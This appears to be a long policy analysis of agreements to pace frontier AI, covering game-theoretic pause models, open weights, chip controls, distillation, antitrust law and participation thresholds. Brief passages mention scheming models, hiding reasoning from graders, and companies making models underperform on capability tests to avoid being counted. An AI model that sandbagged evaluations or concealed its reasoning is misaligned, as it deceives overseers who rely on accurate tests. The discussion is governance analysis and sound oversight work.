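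These produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be for each outcome to occur. The table assumes that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is low (0.1). A value of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

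| Outcome | States equally capable | Leader has an 88% chance if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Subversion | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion resembles an outsider racing while members hold back. With the 88 per cent lead, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. The risk of catastrophe is then 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race, so the leader's pause cuts the risk by more than half even when the laggard does not pause.

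A participation threshold would help in Trust, where each state needs only an assurance about the other. It would do little in Subversion, where the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard's choice therefore doesn't determine whether the leader pauses, and the leader cannot credibly threaten to resume racing.

Roussel and colleagues find that both states become more willing to pause when winning matters less. If the states are equally capable and trust each other, the cost at which both would pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 when the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has almost the same effect.

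The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper models states, so it doesn't show how companies with investors and customers would behave. "Pausing" in the model is also closer to slowing down than to stopping, since a paused leader still wins 62 per cent of the time against a racing laggard in the example above.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The states choose once and can't respond to each other, and both know how costly a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one of them wins, so the loser can't build a dangerous system later. This probably makes outsiders look less dangerous than they are. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more players would make pausing rational in fewer cases.

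### Does publishing weights undermine an agreement?

Open-weight developers and their customers argue that closed models carry their own dangers. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that they would gain most from a crackdown. By 3 August the list had more than 270 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

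The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes three arguments that bear on an agreement:

- Open weights let small companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices.
- Outside researchers can examine the models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders can use them against attackers who have advanced AI.
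- Relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers, whose failures outsiders may be unable to detect.

It concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) sees the letter as an attempt to counter any government move to ban or limit open models on safety grounds.

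Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It agreed with the letter about access, customers' control and, in some uses, competition. But it disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. It proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said testing would have to be global to work.

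The July attack supports the letter's point about defence, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each may be right about different defenders, since a software company can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital.

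The argument about outside research is stronger for scheming. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. If a developer published the weights, independent researchers could examine the model for signs of deception that the developer missed or preferred not to report. But tests of a finished model would not show whether its developer followed the rule on written reasoning.

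Open release is compatible with some agreements but not others. A developer can hide its models' reasoning from graders during training and still publish every model it trains. But once it has published a model's weights, it cannot promise to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, or to block dangerous requests. An agreement limited to training practices could therefore admit open-weight developers, which would leave fewer capable companies outside. At least nine of the twenty Seoul signatories also signed the letter, so a general ban on publishing weights could drive away companies that might otherwise join.

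The letter's concern about concentrated power applies to the agreement too. If a few closed developers adopted common rules and no one else could offer a comparable model, they could charge more and face less scrutiny. Competition from cheap open models limits this. It also pushes members to quit, so drafters who removed it to protect the agreement would also remove a protection for customers.

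## What can signatories do about developers outside, and what does the law allow?

Signatories can restrict what outsiders buy, copy and sell, or offer them benefits for joining. Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, because few companies make them and inspectors can count them. Published model weights are easy to copy, so restrictions on them are much easier to evade than chip restrictions. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down or shut out a rival also risk breaking US antitrust law, which leaves most of these measures to governments.

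### Chips

Only states can impose export controls. The US government restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and the US and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The controls on machines resemble the part of the Montreal Protocol's Article 4 that discouraged members from helping outsiders build CFC plants.

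Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which calls for tighter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites executives at Chinese AI companies who call the shortage of chips a main constraint.

The controls seem to have held back China's supply of chips much more than its models. Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese developers' talent, smuggled chips, offshore data centres and copying. This explanation is hard to refute, because any good Chinese model can count as evidence of loopholes. A better test would be whether the gap widens after governments close the loopholes.

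Smuggling can happen on a large scale. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Advanced chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so servers worth that much would hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Rented computing power

A developer outside the agreement that cannot buy chips can rent them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. As of May 2026, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so this did not breach the controls.

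States could close the gap by requiring licences for large rentals. A cloud company could also refuse outside developers on its own, and three of the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, signed the Seoul commitments. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which a provider can see from its billing records. But the provider may not know who the real customer is, because an outsider can rent through a shell company or divide the work among providers. An outsider can also rent from a provider in a country that has not joined.

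### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can make distillation of its models harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their requests and closing suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic, copiers get around these measures by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. A developer can also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, but then outside researchers can't read the full reasoning either.

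Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from building their own data pipelines. This suggests that distillation is common, but it doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on it. Anthropic adds that distillation still requires a certain minimum of computing power, so chip controls would make it harder. By May 2026, a US House committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation, but Anthropic was still asking Congress to make clear that the practice was illegal.

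Blocking copiers helps members only if the copiers cannot replace what they lose. In the earlier case, members slow by 25 per cent and half of an outsider's progress comes from copying them, so the outsider advances at 87.5 per cent of its old speed and closes a four-month gap in 32 months. If members block the copying and the outsider replaces none of it, its speed drops to 50 per cent and it falls further behind. If it replaces all of it with its own research, it returns to full speed and catches up in 16 months. The block backfires here if the outsider can replace more than three-quarters of what it copied.

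### Market access and government purchasing

A state can stop outside developers from selling models on its territory, or refuse to buy from them itself. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposed the idea because people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That is a good objection to a ban meant to prevent misuse, but a ban could still work as a trade measure by reducing the outside developers' income.

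A ban may cost a developer little income if its model has open weights. The developer earns nothing directly when a company downloads the model and runs it on the company's own servers, so a ban could hurt the company more than the developer. The developer would mainly lose the customers who pay it to run the model for them.

Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 over data security, and DeepSeek kept releasing models. Those bans covered few customers and did not require any safety practice, so they are poor evidence of what a large market could achieve. The European Union's AI Act is a closer precedent, because its duties for general-purpose models apply to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

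A seller could evade a ban on a non-signatory developer's model by modifying it, renaming it and building it into a product. Regulators would then struggle to detect the model, just as customs officers would struggle to tell which circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs.

### Conditions on hosting open weights

Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face could require a safety report before accepting a model. This would do little to stop distribution. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host, and Mistral AI released models the same way later that year. Chinese developers can also use ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site.

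Signatories would have more effect by setting conditions on companies that run open models for paying customers. The largest models need several data-centre chips, which most users rent. If the main cloud companies refused to run a non-signatory's model, ordinary businesses would use it less, but an attacker could still rent machines and load the weights onto them.

The table compares these measures with the conditions that made the ozone trade bans workable. It assumes that the United States and its allies are members and China is not.

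| Measure | Few suppliers? | Traceable? | Do members control most of the supply or market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes, despite smuggling | Yes |
| Limits on cloud access | Fairly few large ones | Partly, through bills and identity checks | Probably |
| Limits on distillation | Yes | Poorly, because copiers use many accounts | Yes, while members lead |
| Market access rules | Yes, for original models | Poorly, once someone modifies a model | Depends on which states apply them |
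| Hosting conditions | No, anyone can host a copy | Poorly | No |

### A penalty that joining would not lift

Chips meet these three conditions best, but current controls don't exempt developers that adopt safer practices. Colombia could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by showing that it complied, but a Chinese developer that stopped showing graders its models' reasoning would still be unable to buy the restricted chips. Anthropic defends the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and its recommendations don't include an offer to lift them in exchange for safer practices.

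In the ten-developer example, if nine members each impose a loss of 0.5 on the tenth developer, it gets 4.5 outside the agreement. If joining ends the penalty, it gets 6.5 inside. If the penalty continues after it joins, it gets only 2. A penalty that applies regardless of membership doesn't change the incentive to join, because the developer still loses 2.5 by joining, as it would with no penalty.

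Members need not lift the whole penalty on a developer that joins. With nine developers already in, the tenth gains by joining if doing so removes more than about 56 per cent of the penalty. Governments could therefore keep the controls that matter most for military purposes and relax others for a developer that had verifiably joined.

Supporters of the current policy could reply that controls are useful even if China never joins. Anthropic believes closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the earlier formula, members with a 12-month lead could halve their speed for two years before an independent outsider caught up, compared with eight months for members with a four-month lead. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance. But to use the controls as leverage, the United States would have to be willing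 to relax some of them, which would shorten the lead.

### What members could offer

Shared safety research is the easiest benefit to offer members, but withholding it from outsiders is risky. If members keep a method for detecting scheming to themselves, outsiders have a reason to join, but the outsiders' models stay more dangerous until they do. Members could publish such methods and withhold benefits that matter less to everyone's safety, such as access to joint testing facilities.

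Early access to a powerful model can be valuable. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a developer that gives a competitor early access also gives it a chance to distil the model.

Computing power may be the strongest inducement to join, because outsiders want it and members can deny it to them. Renting it out is safer than selling chips. If a new member breaks the rules, a cloud company can cut off its access, but the member would keep any chips it had bought.

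Members could also treat developers that follow equivalent practices as members, provided those practices can be checked, or help with compliance costs as the Multilateral Fund did. A fund for AI developers would need to verify those costs, since each applicant would have a reason to exaggerate them. Payments from a government would be legally safer than payments from a rival developer. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company's payment to a rival to delay a competing product can violate antitrust law, and a payment to a rival developer to slow down could look similar.

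### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. For most others, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that an agreement to slow down AI development could count as a restriction of output, which is per se illegal if it serves no other purpose. A safety motive would probably not make it legal. The firm says a court would look much more favourably on a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

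Safety is a weak defence under the rule of reason too. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument because judges applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

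A rule against showing graders a model's reasoning resembles a technical standard and doesn't limit how many models a company trains or how soon it releases them, so a court would more likely apply the rule of reason. Members could argue that the rule gives customers more trustworthy models, which counts as a benefit to competition.

A participation threshold adds legal risk. Plaintiffs in antitrust cases often struggle to prove that competitors agreed on anything, and a signed document that makes each company's restraint depend on its rivals' would be proof of an agreement. A competitor clause that each company writes for itself carries less risk.

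### When members refuse to deal with outsiders

Members who privately agree to deny an outsider chips, cloud services or access to their models may be running an illegal group boycott, which is a joint refusal to deal with another business. Government export restrictions don't require such an agreement among competitors. Since a 1985 ruling, courts have reserved per se treatment, which condemns a boycott without a full inquiry into its effects on competition, mainly for boycotters with market power or control of something competitors need. Frontier developers and their suppliers might well have both.

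An older case resembles the problem of distillation. In the 1930s, dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, and added that they could not have acted together to stop copying even if copying had been unlawful. Each AI developer should therefore decide for itself which accounts to block, even if it warns other developers about fraudulent ones.

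Sharing information carries some risk too. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that an alliance in which large AI companies share sensitive information and security practices could violate Section 1.

### The lawsuit over the September 2026 statements

On 18 September 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for the companies' chatbots and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

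The alleged agreement took place largely on 12 September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing that day, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives who endorse an essay on the same day may have made a pact, or they may hold the same opinion. The Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to prove an agreement. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something as a result.

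ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's decision to slow its own work, as well as companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Supreme Court decisions dating back to 1961 generally protect joint lobbying anyway.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused the separation. That decision did not settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether it was illegal.

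### Legal ways to cooperate

Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Holland & Knight point out that this needs no agreement with rivals, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Amodei's next step does need an agreement, because it involves common safety checkpoints and possibly limits on computing power or on using AI to improve AI. He asked for government mediation or waivers for this step.

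Government mediation alone gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. Companies need an exemption that Congress has authorised.

Antitrust agencies can say in advance what they will not challenge. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department is considering new guidance, and its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Companies can already ask the department to review a specific plan. In a 2014 policy statement, antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a good model for sharing news of jailbreaks or incidents, but it doesn't cover agreements on release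 dates or the pace of development.

Guidance binds only the agency that issues it. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue, as customers did in September. Congress could prevent such suits with an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection. It applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. Neither a US exemption nor US guidance would protect companies from competition authorities in Europe.

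Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the practice directly. Developers would then need no agreement with one another, and the rule would cover American companies that had refused to sign. Foreign developers would remain outside the rule, but the government could use export controls or conditions on market access to influence them.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson criticised companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, which competes with the larger developers, objected to letting a few commercially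 aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver.

Hanley and Rao make the accusation more bluntly in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The newsletter AI Central argues that if Congress turned the voluntary White House accord into law, the accord's six signatories would already have the required teams and auditors, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay for them.

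The companies do not all want the same thing. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

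Former officials also doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. His argument is persuasive for sharing threat information, but it leaves open whether companies could legally agree to slow development.

Anthropic can cite positions it has taken that do not favour it. It opposed the ban on Chinese open-weight models, saying the ban would protect American companies from competition. It also supports industry proposals to exempt less capable models from mandatory safety tests, which would help start-ups and universities but not a smaller company trying to build frontier models.

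A measure can protect incumbents and still reduce risk, so its design matters more than the companies' motives in judging whether it is worth having. An outsider has less reason to suspect a cartel if any developer can join on the same terms, equivalent practices count, and someone other than the incumbents decides who has complied. Controls on chips and copying deserve the same scrutiny, because Anthropic would probably gain customers if its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

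## Where should an AI agreement set its threshold?

A few companies do most frontier AI development, and they differ greatly in size, so an agreement should usually set its threshold as a share of that development. A higher threshold lets more developers keep the agreement from taking effect by refusing to join. Most current proposals name the companies or countries that ought to take part but don't specify how many must join before the obligations bind anyone.

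### Counting five unequal developers

Suppose five developers do all the frontier training in the world. Developer A uses 30 per cent of the computing power, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 10.

A threshold of any three developers would treat A, B and C, which together have 75 per cent, the same as C, D and E, which have only 45. A threshold of four guarantees at least 70 per cent, the combined share of every developer but A. But it also lets D and E block the agreement by staying out, even if the other three have signed. A share threshold of 70 per cent would let those three start.

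A list of required signatories gives every developer on it a veto. It makes sense when a share threshold alone doesn't guarantee the signature of a company that the agreement needs. At 70 per cent, the agreement could take effect without A, so drafters who considered A indispensable would have to name it. At 75 per cent they wouldn't need to, because the other four developers together fall short of the threshold.

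### Which developers can block a share threshold?

If a developer with share *w* refuses, the others have at most 1 − *w*. They cannot reach a threshold *T* if 1 − *w* is less than *T*, so a developer can block the agreement alone when

*w* > 1 − *T*.

| Required share (*T*) | 1 − *T* | Developers that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | None |
| 75% | 25% | A |
| 80% | 20% | A and B |
| 85% | 15% | A, B and C |
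| 90% | 10% | A, B, C and D |
| Above 90% | Below 10% | All five |

These results leave little margin. If A's share grew to 31 per cent, it could block the agreement even with a 70 per cent threshold. Developers can also refuse together, and at current shares eight of the ten possible pairs could block the agreement at that threshold, although no single developer could.

### Why drafters might want some vetoes

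A developer that can block an agreement also has a reason to sign it. Suppose each of the five developers loses 3.5 by adopting the practice, as in the ten-developer example, and every developer gains 1 for each 10 per cent of frontier computing power the practice covers. If all five adopt it, each comes out 6.5 ahead.

At a threshold of 75 per cent, A gets nothing if it refuses, so it signs. B has a reason to refuse, because it would get 7.5 by staying out while the other four signed. At 70 per cent, A also has a reason to refuse, because it would get 7 by staying out. Only a threshold above 90 per cent makes all five signatures necessary.

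Large developers may therefore argue for a threshold that the others can meet without them. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014) modelled different kinds of countries negotiating the threshold before deciding whether to join. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but they found that when a country has bargaining power over the threshold, there can be equilibria in which at least one country free-rides. In the five-developer example, if the others believe that A will refuse to join whatever the threshold is, they will accept 70 per cent, because they get 3.5 each at that threshold and nothing at a higher one. A then gets 7 instead of 6.5.

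Members could prevent this with a small members-only benefit. A gains only 0.5 by staying out, so a benefit worth more than that would bring it in. E would be harder to recruit. If the other four have joined, E gets 9 outside and 6.5 inside, so the benefit would have to exceed 2.5.

The result depends on who bears the cost. If each developer's cost rose with its size, at 3.5 for each 10 per cent of computing power, A, with 30 per cent, would bear a cost of 10.5 for a benefit of 10 even if everyone joined. A would refuse to join even if that ended the agreement, so any threshold above 70 per cent would fail unless the others compensated it. Drafters who don't know the largest developer's costs have a good reason to set a threshold that the others can meet without it.

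### A share of what?

Computing power is the most natural measure of size for a rule about training, but companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Counting every chip would give too much weight to a company that mostly runs finished models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, proposes that auditors with extensive internal access check how much computing power each company devotes to each purpose. The same auditors could measure each company's share of training compute for a participation threshold.

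Auditors can't count compute they don't know about, though, and AI Futures Project warns of "dark compute" that nobody monitors. Suppose an agreement takes effect once signatories hold 75 per cent of all compute. If they have 75 of the 100 known units and an outsider secretly has another ten, their real share is about 68 per cent, so the agreement would start below its threshold.

Revenue is easier to audit, but it would understate the importance of open-weight developers, who earn nothing directly when someone downloads a model. Scores on a capability index don't add up to 100 per cent, so they can't serve as shares. They are better suited to deciding who counts as a frontier developer, for instance anyone whose best model is within ten points of the leader's. A company could then avoid being counted by making its model underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could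 probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and examining the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Each company also has a reason to misreport its size. At a threshold of 75 per cent, B has no veto with a share of 25 per cent but would have one with 26. Independent evaluators could check its claim, but their access may be incomplete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Who pays the evaluator also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with such a contract shouldn't also certify the share that determines whether its client has a veto.

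Drafters could avoid repeated disputes by fixing every company's share as of one date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with countries' 1990 emissions. But in AI, those figures might be badly out of date within two years.

### When a threshold stops being met

An agreement can fall below its threshold without losing a member. Suppose signatories have 80 per cent of frontier computing power and the threshold is 75 per cent. If a new company enters without signing, and has a fifth as much computing power as everyone else combined, the signatories' share drops to 67 per cent.

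Gradual growth can have the same effect, especially if restraint makes members grow more slowly. Suppose members increase their computing power by 20 per cent a year and outsiders by 50 per cent.

| Years after the start | Members' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 62% |

Drafters have to decide in advance what happens if the members' share of computing power later falls below the threshold. If the agreement continues, as most treaties do, members stay bound under conditions they would not have accepted at the start. If it lapses at once, an outsider can end it by buying more chips.

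A buffer would reduce that danger. The agreement could start at 75 per cent and lapse only if the share fell below 65, which in this example would happen in the fourth year. But a buffer makes it easier for members to leave. Suppose B, C, D and E start an agreement with exactly 70 per cent, and it lapses only below 60. If E leaves, the others still have 60 per cent, so they remain bound and E gets 6 outside instead of 3.5 inside. Without the buffer, E's departure would end the agreement and leave E with nothing.

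Drafters could apply the buffer when outsiders grow or a new company appears, but let the agreement lapse if a member's departure takes participation below the original threshold. Members that want to continue could still agree to do so, which makes the threat of a lapse weaker than the clause suggests.

An agreement also needs a re-triggering rule, which sets when suspended obligations resume. The simplest rule is that they resume automatically, without new signatures, once the members' share recovers. If members had to ratify again, each could hold out for better terms. But automatic resumption could switch the obligations on and off too often, since training runs last for months. Measuring shares twice a year and giving members a few weeks' notice before the obligations resume would prevent most of this switching.

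### Exit clauses and expiry dates

If an agreement lapsed suddenly, everyone could be in more danger than if it had never started. AI Futures Project points out that during a long international slowdown, members might accumulate large amounts of computing power that they don't use to improve capabilities. If the agreement then dissolved, they could start using all of it for that purpose at once. The organisation's longer plan, *AI 2040*, would deter this by making each side able to destroy the other's computing power. Companies could adopt a milder safeguard by releasing members from a speed limit in steps over several months.

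An exit clause should require notice for a similar reason. If a developer has to wait three months after announcing its departure, the others have time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its absence. The developer would remain bound during that period but could use it to gather data and plan a large training run, so evaluators would have to stay until the notice expired.

An expiry date is useful because the facts behind the threshold change quickly. A two-year agreement lets the parties update the list of developers, the measure of size and the practice itself. It suits a rule on written reasoning, which members may need to revise. But every renewal is a new negotiation in which a large developer can use its veto. The agreement could instead renew automatically unless members with, say, 30 per cent of the computing power object. That would keep the review without giving every large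 member a veto. In the five-developer example, A could still stop the renewal alone, but B could not.

### Different thresholds for different obligations

One agreement can contain several obligations that start at different levels of participation. Drafters would not have to choose between an early start and protection for members, because cheap obligations could begin while the expensive ones waited. With the five developers, the stages might look like this:

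| Obligation | When it binds | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Admit independent evaluators | On signature | Nobody |
| Keep graders away from written reasoning | At 70% | Nobody |
| Slow the growth of capabilities | At 90% | A, B, C and D |

The requirement for evaluators takes effect first because evaluators can verify the later stages, and because a company benefits from finding its own failures whatever its rivals do. The limit on the pace of development takes effect last because developers outside the agreement use the slowdown to catch up. Staging also limits the damage if membership falls. At 80 per cent, the pace limit ends but the rule on written reasoning remains.

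The obligation that is easiest to agree on may need the most participants to work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of international agreement that Dario Amodei has suggested. He expects governments to accept a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, more readily than shared testing before release. He considers a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. But a ban on helping with biological weapons does little if one capable model remains available without safeguards, while a speed limit can gain time even if a competitor that is far behind refuses to join.

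### What the proposals require

Coordinated pausing, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, is the oldest of the proposals. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one finds a serious problem, it pauses related work and notifies the others, which also pause until adequate safeguards are in place. The scheme sets no minimum number of developers that must accept it before it takes effect. Developers that don't join face public pressure.

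The condition in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, concerns danger rather than membership. States would set a level of training computation above which auditors would examine a model and its developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, also published a draft international agreement in 2025. It goes much further, with limits on the size of training runs and on research towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The researchers admit that this would be costly for industry and financial markets but consider racing more dangerous. They want the United States and China to lead the coalition, which makes both countries indispensable in practice. As a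 last resort, members could use force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that had never joined. This penalty would be much heavier than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and it could start a war if members misjudged what an outsider was doing.

The AI Futures Project would begin with US law. The government could order a temporary pause, or require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research with published results, leaving only 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Alternatively, it could bar companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk.

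New entrants would add risk even under that cap. AI Futures Project gives an example with three frontier companies, each allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one company would cause a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42 per cent. A fourth company that kept to the same limit would raise the chance to about 52 per cent. Even if every developer joined the agreement, the limit for each company would therefore have to fall as the number of companies rose, to keep the total risk from growing.

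Chinese developers would stay outside this plan at first, though China might adopt similar rules. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind American developers but would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because it would have less to copy. If China got too close, the US government could let its own companies speed up. In effect, the plan has an exit clause that one non-signatory could trigger.

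### Amodei's plan: democracies first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps that need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. His company committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, so that step had no participation threshold. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

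For the second step, Amodei specifies who is eligible but not how many must agree. He prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time. A threshold would help most with these voluntary standards, but he does not say whether four companies could start if a fifth refused.

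Non-signatory developers in other democracies would presumably face their own governments' rules. Amodei would negotiate with China while restricting chips and copying. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. His plan could therefore begin without China, though it gives a Chinese developer little reason to join later.

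In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing. It also described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

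thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included "all relevant parties". If he would, his objection concerns participation, and a threshold could in principle meet it. If he wouldn't, no number of signatories would change his position. Amodei's other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely, suggest that participation is only part of his objection.

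### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 has six company signatories, but it recommends much more than it promises. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
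- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies examines the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe each company should" adopt the controls, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The recommendation covers every frontier company, including non-signatories, but only the six signatories promise to meet.

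The accord has no participation threshold and no consequences for companies that stay out. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. In *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety considers the commitments little stronger than the ones companies had already made, but points out that the text leaves room for later laws. Such a law could bind Microsoft and Amazon without their signatures.

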